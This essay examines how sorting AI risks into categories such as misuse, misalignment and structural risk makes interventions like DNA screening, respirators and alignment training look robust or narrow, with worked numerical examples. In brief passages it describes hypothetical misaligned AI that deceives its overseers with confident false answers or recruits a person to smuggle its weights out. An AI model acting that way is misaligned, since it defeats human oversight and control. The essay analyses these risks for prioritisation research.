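# How the division of AI risks into threat models makes interventions look robust or narrow

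## Threat models, risk categories and what "robust" means

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. The possible harms vary widely. A terrorist might get a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, an AI system might pursue aims its developers never gave it, or the spread of AI through an economy might leave people worse off without anyone intending it. Researchers, companies, governments and charitable funders have limited money and staff, so they have to choose among interventions, meaning anything people do to lower a risk, such as a training method, a law or a stockpile of masks.

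Many people who work on AI risk prefer interventions that help against several kinds of threat. They call these interventions robust, and those that help against only one or a few kinds narrow. This preference seems sensible, but the number of kinds an intervention helps against depends partly on how someone has sorted the threats, and people sort them in many ways. How much does a claim of robustness depend on the intervention itself, and how much on the sorting?

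### Scenarios, threat models and divisions

A scenario is a specific course of events that leads to harm. For instance, a man with no laboratory training gets advice from a chatbot, grows a virus in a rented garage and releases it at an airport. A different virus or airport would make it a different scenario. A threat model describes more generally who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources, so it covers many scenarios. The man at the airport belongs to a threat model that a TIME article calls the "lone wolf virus terrorist". The article argues that AI companies and their partners concentrate on this model and neglect states and terrorist groups.

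The term "threat model" is familiar from computer security, where an engineer decides in advance what an attacker can do (for example, how much money they have, which passwords they know and whether they have an accomplice inside the company) and builds defences against that attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. Chin instead describes a risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, these are an AI model that can help make one, the release of the agent, and mass injury and death. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, uses the term for an account of how developers arrive at powerful AI together with an account of how that AI leads to catastrophe. A wide sense that covers harms with or without an attacker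 is the most useful for comparing interventions, because work to prevent both kinds draws on the same money.

A division is a way of sorting scenarios into categories. The same scenarios allow many divisions. A common one in AI safety has three categories:

- Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from the company Google DeepMind, give the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help.
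- Misalignment is harm that an AI system causes by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In their example, the system gives confident answers that survive human checking although it knows them to be wrong.
- Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single one at fault. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, have a plain case, which they call systemic: AI-generated content floods the sources people rely on until they can hardly tell truth from fiction. Stopping any one publisher would change little.

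A scenario can belong to two categories at once. For example, Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company.

### Three meanings of "robust"

An intervention may be robust by count, meaning it helps in most or all categories in a given division of AI risks. *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021) uses "robustly good approaches" in a similar sense, for work that seems good in many possible scenarios and does not depend on a particular account of what goes wrong. One of its examples is interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. Interpretability might reveal a system's hidden aims before release, and it might also help rival owners of powerful AI to cooperate. Nanda warns that having many arguments in favour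 of an approach is a rough heuristic, and that the downsides may still outweigh the upsides.

The count is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to settle which threat is most likely, a question that may have no good answer. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI risk has neither the record of past events that lets an insurer price car accidents nor the precise model that lets a poker player work out the odds. Forecasters' estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. The paper therefore recommends that policymakers prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, similarly advises planners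 to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of debating precise probabilities.

I would be too quick, though, to conclude from this that counting avoids probabilities altogether.

Counting categories gives each one equal weight, whether it contains half the total risk or a hundredth of it. Whoever draws up the list therefore sets the weights, probably without meaning to.

Other people call an intervention "robust" if it helps in the worst category, the one with the most harm at stake, whatever it does elsewhere. One reason to plan this way is that, in the experience of Sarma and colleagues, preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that also help in easier ones. This can't hold everywhere, since a method for catching an AI system that deceives its developers does little about fake pictures that people make with obedient systems.

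The remaining meaning is that the intervention removes much of the total risk. Suppose the first category holds a share w₁ of all the risk and the intervention removes a fraction r₁ of what is there, and so on through the list. If the categories do not overlap, the weighted reduction is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Suppose one category holds 60 per cent of all risk. An intervention that halves the risk in that category removes 30 per cent of the total but counts as narrow, while one that cuts the risk in every category by 5 per cent removes only 5 per cent of the total but counts as robust. Most people would choose the first if they could have only one. But to know that they faced this choice, they would need to know each category's share of the total risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can supply those shares.

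RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a method called Robust Decision Making, which avoids both the shares and the tally. Analysts run computer models of a plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, then look for what distinguishes the conditions where the plan fails from those where it succeeds. This requires models that turn assumptions into outcomes, so the method will be hard to apply to AI catastrophes if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the lack of precise models.

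### Respirators: two threats, one or none

A respirator, a mask that filters the air its wearer breathes, protects against an airborne pathogen whoever released it. Suppose one funder lists pathogens released by people with AI's help and pathogens released by a misaligned AI system as separate threats. Respirators then cover two threats. If a second funder has a single entry for any capable adversary, human or AI, the same respirators cover one.

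The masks might even cover no AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that biological weapons are a real danger, but they decline to call bioterrorism an AI risk, any more than it is an internet risk. A funder who shared their view could buy the same masks for the same people and classify them under pandemic preparedness instead of AI risk.

All three counts rest on a physical fact. Andrew Snyder-Beattie's *The Four Pillars*, a proposal for biological defence, describes its physical measures as robustly "future-proof" because they exploit constraints that every pathogen faces. Whether this claim about pathogens and barriers is true does not depend on how anyone lists the attackers.

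### How current overviews sort the risks

No list of AI risks is standard, so people can get different counts of how many risks an intervention addresses. Chin went through more than a dozen overviews of catastrophic AI risk, found divisions into two, three, four and six categories, and judged the coverage and sorting "fairly subjective".

Frameworks differ in how they sort risks as much as in how many categories they use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks by mechanism of harm. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026), a review, includes a list of four categories of catastrophic risk, one of which is competition between developers. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes a "risk atlas" that sorts risks by where they originate. It also describes a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)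 that gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them twice, once by source and once by consequence.

| Overview | Main categories | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grey and Segerie | misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | who or what bears primary responsibility |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | misuse, malfunctions, systemic risks | mechanism of harm |
| Shah and colleagues | misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | which actor, if any, has bad intent |
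| List in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* | malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AI | source of the danger |
| Risk atlas in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* | training data, inference, output, non-technical, agentic | where the risk originates |
| Chin | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; geopolitical risk | commonly discussed types of catastrophe |

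The lists differ more than they appear to. Take an AI system that runs a power grid, does not know that a line needs maintenance, and burns it out. Shah and colleagues class this as a mistake, which they separate from misalignment. Under the definitions in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, both this failure and an AI system's deception of its operators are malfunctions. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as an amplifier of every risk category. Suppose an engineer adds a check on each of the system's actions before it takes effect, and the check catches some mistakes and some deception. It covers two of Shah and colleagues' four areas and one of the international report's three.

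Taxonomies also differ in where they put misuse. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the literature on AI ethics with the literature on AI safety and derives a separate list from each. The ethics list has a category for malicious use, while the safety list puts the design of biochemical weapons under "domain-specific risks", together with AI-assisted coups, and misuse of a system by outsiders under "adversarial attacks". Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who sort by accountability, have one type for weaponisation by criminals and another for weaponisation by states, so a safeguard that stops both counts as addressing two types of risk. Chin divides risks more finely, along seven dimensions that include intent, the entity that causes the harm, and whether one agent or several are involved. Six dimensions have two values and one has three, which makes 192 possible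 combinations.

The overviews are not at fault for this. Shah and colleagues and *International AI Safety Report 2026* both state that their categories overlap and leave things out, and Grey and Segerie write that they chose theirs for explanation. Problems arise when someone uses a list made for explanation to score interventions. A list can also affect later evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the MIT taxonomy of consequences to define the risks that its 272 experts ranked.

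### When a claim of robustness is an artifact

A claim of robustness is at least partly an artifact of the categories if redrawing them changes the claim while the intervention and the world stay the same. The respirators' drop from two threats to one is an example.

Counts of categories are the most sensitive to how risks are grouped. The worst category can change too, because merging several moderate dangers may produce a category with more harm at stake than the previous worst. The weighted reduction stays the same as long as each scenario keeps its share of the risk and the intervention's effect on each scenario stays fixed, since regrouping the terms of a sum does not change the sum.

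Some changes of verdict are harmless. Researchers may split a category because they have learned something, for example that a filter which stops one kind of agent lets another through, and the new verdict then reflects that knowledge as well as the new list. A high count can also be informative when the line between two categories follows a real dispute. Someone who doubts that an AI system will ever release a pathogen and someone who thinks this is the main danger can agree to buy respirators without settling their dispute first, because respirators cover both threats. The count of two is much less informative when respirators are compared with another intervention whose benefits all happen to fall inside one category.

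## A worked example: five scenarios divided four ways

Respirators covered two threats on one funder's list and one on another's. The following example shows how much such counts can change when the same risks are divided differently, and which measures of robustness stay the same. The numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from a survey or model.

Suppose all the risk from AI lies in five scenarios, each of which is really a narrow group of scenarios. In the first, a terrorist makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help. In the second, a state weapons programme makes one in its own laboratories. In the third, a misaligned AI system tries to make one but has to order DNA and equipment from commercial suppliers. In the fourth, another misaligned system tries to make one in its own facilities. The fifth is structural harm without an attack, such as the flood of AI-generated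 content.

A funder is comparing three interventions: DNA synthesis screening, respirators and alignment training. In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check the customer and the sequence before they ship. Alignment training is any training meant to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intended.

| Scenario | Share of risk | Removed by screening | Removed by respirators | Removed by alignment training |
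|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist helped by AI | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| State weapons programme | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Misaligned AI, commercial suppliers | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Misaligned AI, own facilities | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Structural harm, no attack | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The pattern in the screening column has some basis in fact. According to the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and a small number of providers dominate the supply of complex genes. Screening therefore hampers attackers who have to buy DNA or RNA, and the example assumes it does nothing to stop those who can make their own.

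Each share combines how likely a scenario is with how much harm it would do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the product of how often someone starts a chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. A scenario's share is its product divided by the sum of all the products.

With the shares in the table as wᵢ and the fractions removed as rᵢ, the weighted reduction Σ wᵢrᵢ comes to:

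- Screening: 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.28
- Respirators: 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.34
- Alignment training: 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.20

No entry in the table is negative, though an intervention that raised the risk in some scenario would have a negative entry there.

### Four divisions and four sets of counts

Four people sort the five scenarios differently. The first sorts them by source, into misuse, misalignment and structural risk. The second sorts them only by whether there is an adversary. The third, a biosecurity specialist, sorts them by where the attacker gets materials, into attacks that use outside suppliers, attacks that use the attacker's own facilities, and scenarios with no attack. The fourth keeps every scenario separate. The next table shows what each intervention removes from the categories of the three coarser divisions.

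| Division | Category | Share | Screening | Respirators | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By source | Misuse | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| | Misalignment | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| | Structural risk | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| By adversary | Any adversary | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.225 |
| | No adversary | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| By supply | Outside suppliers | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
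| | Own facilities | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | No attack | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Counting needs a threshold. Say that an intervention covers a category if it removes at least 0.25 of the risk there.

| Division | Screening | Respirators | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| By source | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| By adversary | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| By supply | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
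| Every scenario separately | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Weighted reduction under every division | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Two people who agree about every number in the first table can still disagree about whether screening is robust. One who sorts the scenarios by source would call it as robust as respirators, and would call alignment training narrow. One who sorts them by supply would call screening narrow too.

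The tie between screening and respirators is especially misleading. Respirators remove at least as much risk as screening in all five scenarios, and more in two of them, so cost is the only reason someone who accepts the first table could prefer screening. The count by source hides this difference because both interventions clear the threshold in the same two categories.

The counts also depend on the threshold. Screening removes only 0.27 of the misalignment risk, so with a threshold of 0.3 its count by source would fall to 1 of 3. With a threshold of 0.2, alignment training would cover two of the three supply categories.

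### What merging and splitting can change

Regrouping scenarios only rearranges the terms of the weighted reduction. A category's share W is the sum of its scenarios' shares wᵢ. The fraction R that an intervention removes from the category is the sum of wᵢrᵢ over those scenarios, divided by W. Multiplying R by W gives the category's contribution to the total, and since W cancels, that contribution is the sum of the original wᵢrᵢ terms.

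This works only if the analyst also weights scenarios by their shares within each category. Screening removes 0.4 of the risk from one misaligned system and none from the other. The plain average of these two reductions is 0.2, below the threshold, while the weighted average is 0.27, above it. An analyst who used plain averages would get a different count and, after multiplying by the category shares, a different total.

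Counts have no such protection. When two categories merge, the fraction removed from the new one lies between the two old fractions:

R = (W₁R₁ + W₂R₂) / (W₁ + W₂)

When two categories are merged, an intervention that covered both also covers the new one, so the number of categories it covers falls by one. Screening and respirators each lose one this way when misuse and misalignment become "any adversary". If an intervention covered only one of the two, whether it covers the merged category depends on how much of the combined risk each contributes. Alignment training removes 0.6 of the misalignment risk and none of the misuse risk. Because misuse has the larger share, the training removes only 0.225 of the merged risk and no longer covers any category.

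Splitting works in reverse, so it can never lower the number of covered categories. An advocate can therefore raise an intervention's count by splitting a category it covers. Suppose someone divides "misaligned AI, own facilities" into three scenarios, according to whether the system built its facilities, seized them or rented them under a false name, and alignment training removes 0.6 of the risk in each. Alignment training then covers four of seven scenarios, respirators three and screening two, so alignment training now has the highest count even though its weighted reduction is the smallest.

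People who plan for the worst case may care about the category with the most harm at stake, or about the category where an intervention does least. An intervention's worst-category score is the fraction of harm it removes in the category where it does least. Screening and respirators score 0 under all four divisions, because neither reduces structural harm. Alignment training scores 0 when risks are divided by source, because it does nothing about misuse. Merging misuse with misalignment raises its score to 0.10, although the training still does nothing about the terrorist.

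Merging two categories never lowers the worst-category score, because the merged fraction is an average of the two original fractions and so is at least as high as the lower one. If all the scenarios are merged into one category called "AI risk", the worst-category score equals the weighted reduction. A planner who wants this score to be informative therefore has to keep scenarios separate when the intervention performs very differently in them.

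That rule doesn't hold for the category with the most harm at stake. Screening removes 0.40 of that category's risk when the scenarios are divided by source, 0.35 when divided by adversary, 0.47 when divided by supply, and 0.50 when each scenario is its own category.

### Leaving a scenario out

Regrouping keeps all five scenarios, but people also disagree about which scenarios belong on the list. Suppose a funder decides to leave structural harm to others. When the remaining scenarios are divided by source, screening and respirators each cover 2 of 2 categories, so someone promoting either one could truthfully claim that it helps against every threat in scope. Their worst-category scores by source rise from 0 to 0.27 for screening and 0.30 for respirators. As fractions of the risk still in scope, the weighted reductions become 0.35 for screening, 0.425 for respirators and 0.225 for alignment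 training, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

Even the weighted reduction depends on which scenarios the total includes, and changing them can reorder the interventions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count bioterrorism as an AI risk, so a funder who follows them would drop the terrorist scenario and keep the other four. Alignment training would then move from last place to first, removing 0.33 of the remaining risk, compared with 0.23 for respirators and 0.13 for screening.

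### The trouble with the weighted total

Once the scope is settled, the weighted reduction is arithmetically the right measure to use instead of a count of categories. But it requires someone to fill in the column of shares, which counting lets people avoid.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI have gone further than most in trying. They report a shortage of data on harm directly traceable to AI, so they ask experts for ranges instead of single figures and combine the answers by simulation. Because few people know both AI and the relevant kind of harm, they also explore using language models as substitute estimators. They do not claim that the method suits diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption, so it offers little help with the example's last row. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that it is hard to model how the probability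 of one step in a scenario depends on the others.

There is better evidence for the biological rows. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts also expected the risk to fall back close to the baseline if mandatory screening of DNA orders were combined with closed model weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. That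 judgment is about the closest anyone has come to a real entry for the screening column, but it covers the three measures together, not screening alone.

Estimates of AI catastrophe as a whole vary far more. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent. Track records can't show which group is right. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a hypothetical forecaster who is perfect except that they never go below 1 per cent, even for one-in-a-million events. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person is worse than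 a perfect forecaster.

But these disputes are mostly about the level of risk, and the weighted reduction depends only on each scenario's share of it. Two people could differ a hundredfold about the total and still agree that the terrorist scenario accounts for 40 per cent of it. I think this is the best defence of the weighted total, and it gets too little attention.

But small differences in the shares can change the ranking. Moving 8 percentage points from the terrorist to the misaligned AI with its own facilities puts alignment training ahead of screening, and moving 15 puts it ahead of respirators as well. I don't expect people who disagree about whether misaligned AI is a serious danger at all to agree on the shares that closely.

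Forecasters also don't always agree on which catastrophes to attribute to AI. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert attributed 67 per cent of global catastrophic risk this century to AI, assuming AI advances rapidly. Those who gave higher figures argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while those who gave lower figures treated the main non-AI paths as separate risks. They therefore disagree partly about how to divide the risks, and experiments have found that the way a list is divided can change the probabilities people give.

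Respirators do at least as well as screening in every scenario, so their weighted reduction is at least as high whatever the shares are. Decision theorists call this dominance. It is the most secure kind of robustness claim, but it is rarely enough to choose between interventions, because in most pairs, such as screening and alignment training, each intervention does better than the other in some scenario.

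### Equal weights and the principle of indifference

A funder with no idea of the shares might weight every category equally. Here is the result if the funder also weights scenarios equally within each category.

| Division | Screening | Respirators | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| By source | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| By adversary | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| By supply | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Every scenario separately | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

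Respirators rank first under three of the divisions, and alignment training ranks first under the fourth. The ranking changes because the weight the funder gives to structural harm depends on how the scenarios are divided. That weight is a third when they are divided by source or by supply, a half when they are divided by adversary, and a fifth when each scenario stands alone.

Philosophers have known this difficulty for over a century as a problem for the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Norton's *Problems for Probability* quotes Keynes's formulation, which says that if there is no known reason to favour one of several alternatives over another, each has an equal probability. Keynes immediately warned that the rule can lead to contradictions. If nobody has seen a book's cover, the rule gives red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red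 or not red. The same reasoning gives black and blue one half each, so the probabilities already add up to one and a half.

*Principles of Indifference*, by Eva, discusses a case with the same structure, taken from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of at most 2 feet. If we treat lengths of 0 to 1 foot and 1 to 2 feet as equally likely, the probability that a side is shorter than 1 foot is a half. But the area of a face is at most 4 square feet, and if we treat four equal ranges of area as equally likely, the probability that a face is smaller than 1 square foot is a quarter. A side is shorter than 1 foot exactly when its face is smaller than 1 square foot, so the same fact has received two probabilities. *Typical Worlds* (2019), which discusses a similar cube, observes that which partition (a division into exclusive alternatives) seems natural often just depends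 on one's interests, as with the biosecurity specialist who sorted by supply.

Dropping probabilities and choosing by some other rule would not help the funder much, as Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. He begins with two options and two possible states of the world. The first option yields 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while the second option yields 1 and 7. If the states get equal weight, the first option wins with an average of 5 against 4. Splitting the second state into two duplicates swaps the averages, so the second option wins. Critics think this refutes equal weighting, because a duplicate adds no information.

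In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor stated the demand that duplicates should not matter as a formal axiom for decision rules, "Column Duplication". Gustafsson proves that this demand conflicts with conditions most people would want to keep. His proof needs only three options, and it splits the second state into two that are duplicates for options A and B.

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
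|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, A yields 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, and B yields the reverse. We have no reason to think either state more likely, so the two options are equally good, and if duplicates do not matter they stay equally good after the split. C is B with the outcomes in states 1 and 2b swapped, so B and C are equally good too. A is therefore as good as C. But C matches A in two states and beats it in the third, so by dominance C is better. Avoiding this contradiction means giving up at least one of the rule that duplicates do not matter, the symmetry between states, the transitivity of "equally good", the principle that adding an option does not change how two others compare, or dominance.

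Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, can violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it does better in some scenarios and worse in none. The worst-category score can too. It ties respirators with screening at 0 under every division, although respirators are better in two scenarios and worse in none.

One reply philosophers have offered to the partition problem is to look for a privileged partition, usually the finest. This works for two fair coins, where "one head" covers two of the four outcomes, but there the physics of tossing already makes the four equally likely. Norton objects that many problems have no finest partition, since any band of colours divides into narrower bands, and that others have several equally good ones. His example is a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares in five rows and five columns. If each row has a probability of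 one fifth, the single squares at the top and bottom have one fifth each, so the central column, which contains both, has at least two fifths, compared with only one fifth if the columns are equally likely instead.

Others use imprecise probabilities, which let a person with no evidence hold a wide range instead of a single number. Eva reports objections by the philosopher Susanna Rinard that most versions of this approach require indifference where it is plainly wrong and make learning from evidence impossible. Norton would represent complete ignorance without probabilities, giving the same neutral value to every outcome that may or may not happen, including combinations of outcomes.

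Eva thinks Norton's view goes too far. It implies that someone who knows nothing about the cubes should be as confident that a face measures 1 to 2 square feet as that it measures 1 to 4. That person would refuse to pay even a cent to swap a million-dollar bet on the narrow range for the same bet on the wide one. Eva's own solution has people compare their confidence in different possibilities and lets them leave some pairs unranked. This seems to me the most honest of these replies for a funder, but a partial ranking doesn't provide the shares needed to calculate a weighted total.

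### Even the finest list is a choice

The fourth person in the example, who kept every scenario separate, faces the same problems, because the five scenarios were already groups. Murray and colleagues call the risk space vast, break it down by actor, target and method of attack, and model only the combinations they judge most relevant. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a textbook chapter, states that any risk analysis has infinitely many possible scenarios, and that analysts often add one more entry for everything else. Nobody can say with much confidence what share to assign to "everything else", or how much of it a mask would remove.

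Even dominance can disappear when the list of scenarios is made finer. Suppose the terrorist's 0.40 consists of 0.30 for airborne pathogens and 0.10 for contaminated food. Respirators remove two thirds of the airborne risk and none of the food risk, which is still half of the 0.40, as in the first table. Screening removes half of each. The weighted reductions are still 0.34 and 0.28, but respirators no longer dominate because screening does better against contaminated food, and a funder who worries mostly about food could now reasonably choose screening.

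## Structural risk as a category of harm or as a view of every harm

The worked example treated structural harm as a kind of event, alongside attacks by people and by AI systems, and gave it its own row and a fifth of all the risk. The article that introduced the idea mostly describes structure as something to look for behind any harm. A funder who switches between these descriptions may get a different count for respirators, and even a different weighted total for a measure that eases competition between AI developers.

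### Adding structure to accidents and misuse

In 2019, most people who divided AI risks used two categories, misuse and accidents. An accident meant harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before a harm, meaning the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Policy then concentrates on that step, with ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain of causes is often much longer, which gives policy more places to intervene.

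Their historical example is the railways of 1914. European armies depended on timetables that interlocked so tightly that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, the trains contributed to a catastrophe even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them.

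Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest testing whether a risk is structural by imagining that one person had behaved differently. A less malicious user could prevent many cases of misuse, and a more careful engineer could prevent many accidents, but a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

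AI can change the situation people are in, and that situation can also change how they build AI. For example, if better data collection lets one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The war that follows need not involve any AI system. The influence ran the other way before a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

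The article supports two readings of "structural". Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure a perspective that should complement the misuse and accident perspectives, and they apply it to the Uber crash, which looks like a plain accident. They also write that some risks, such as the nuclear example, do not fit the old categories. A reader could reasonably conclude that structural risk is a third category, as several of the overviews that list structural or systemic risks have done.

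Meanwhile, "misalignment" was replacing "accident" in many lists. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, still distinguished the two. In misalignment, the AI wanted the bad outcome and its creators did not, while an accident was an error whose result nobody in power wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described the debate as largely about deliberate misuse and misaligned systems. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), xAI's two major categories in 2025 were malicious use and loss of control.

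The newer term, "misalignment", covers less than the older one, "accident". A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because it classifies them as a shadow has an accident without pursuing any aim, so a list with only misuse and misalignment has no obvious place for the crash. Google DeepMind's category for mistakes could include it, but the company's plan sets structural risks aside.

### Why a share of risk may make no sense

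If structural risk is a third kind of event, then some scenarios are structural and others are not. The structural ones make up some share of the total, and an intervention either covers them or misses them.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written with Jess Whittlestone, defends the other reading, that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. Taking this perspective means asking how incentives make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. The post says that if structure is only a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, or how much to prioritise structural risk. It suggests asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, and how much changing people's incentives would lower that risk compared with other interventions.

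In the worked example, treating structure as a view of every harm moves it from the column of shares to the columns of reductions. A measure that changes incentives then needs an entry in every row, whether large, small or zero.

The Uber crash shows the problem with dividing harm into shares by cause. Without the pressure from competitors and the new chief executive, the engineers would probably have left the brake on. More cautious engineers would have left it on despite the pressure. Removing either cause would have prevented the crash, so if we assign each cause the share of harm that its removal would prevent, the shares add up to 200 per cent.

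The post still uses categories. It describes one group of AI risks with structural causes and another of risks that seem unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war, but that AI makes more likely. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. For instance, researchers who need publications may release a language model that other people use for mass misinformation. A footnote also allows a category for risks where structural causes are especially important, as long as whoever uses it says that this is what they mean and accepts that its boundaries are vague.

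In a later comment, the author was less attached to these ideas. When something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of the three. One could sort each risk by what it mostly comes from, but the author found it unclear what "mostly" means and thought the labels added confusion. This vagueness is a problem for funders. Suppose a scenario accounts for 20 per cent of all risk, and one analyst attributes just over half of it to incentives while another attributes just under half. They almost agree, but the whole 20 per cent falls into a different category depending on whose estimate the funder uses.

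### Blame, intention and accountability

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, attacked the old pair of categories more sharply. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because much of the harm will fall on other people, as with climate change. Krueger argues that calling the result an accident lets developers off too lightly, since they should have known better and some certainly did. The word "misuse" suggests malicious intent, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

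Krueger also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommended the *Clarifications* post as a primer, although that post warns against this kind of claim. Krueger's claim is compatible with the post if it means that incentives play a large part in most scenarios, but not if it means that most scenarios belong in a separate category from accidents and misuse.

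Several people replied that calling something an "accident" does not excuse anyone. Steven Byrnes mentioned the Three Mile Island accident, for which a presidential commission assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah pointed out that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

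Byrnes also defended the underlying distinction. An AI system might kill everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, or because they wanted it to. Newcomers often assume that anyone who worries about AI means the second case, so Byrnes wanted a way to name the first. Rob Bensinger likewise sorted risks by what developers intend. In Bensinger's view, if someone tries to become dictator with an AI system and loses control of it, the outcome counts as an accident because that person's wishes no longer affect it.

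Much of this exchange is about the connotations of a word, which don't affect how well any intervention works. Byrnes's distinction does matter for choosing interventions, because training a system to do what its developers intend could help in the first case but would not in the second. But Byrnes agreed that two categories are too few. In one of his examples, two countries at war each have an AI system that does what its generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Byrnes would call this neither misuse nor an accident.

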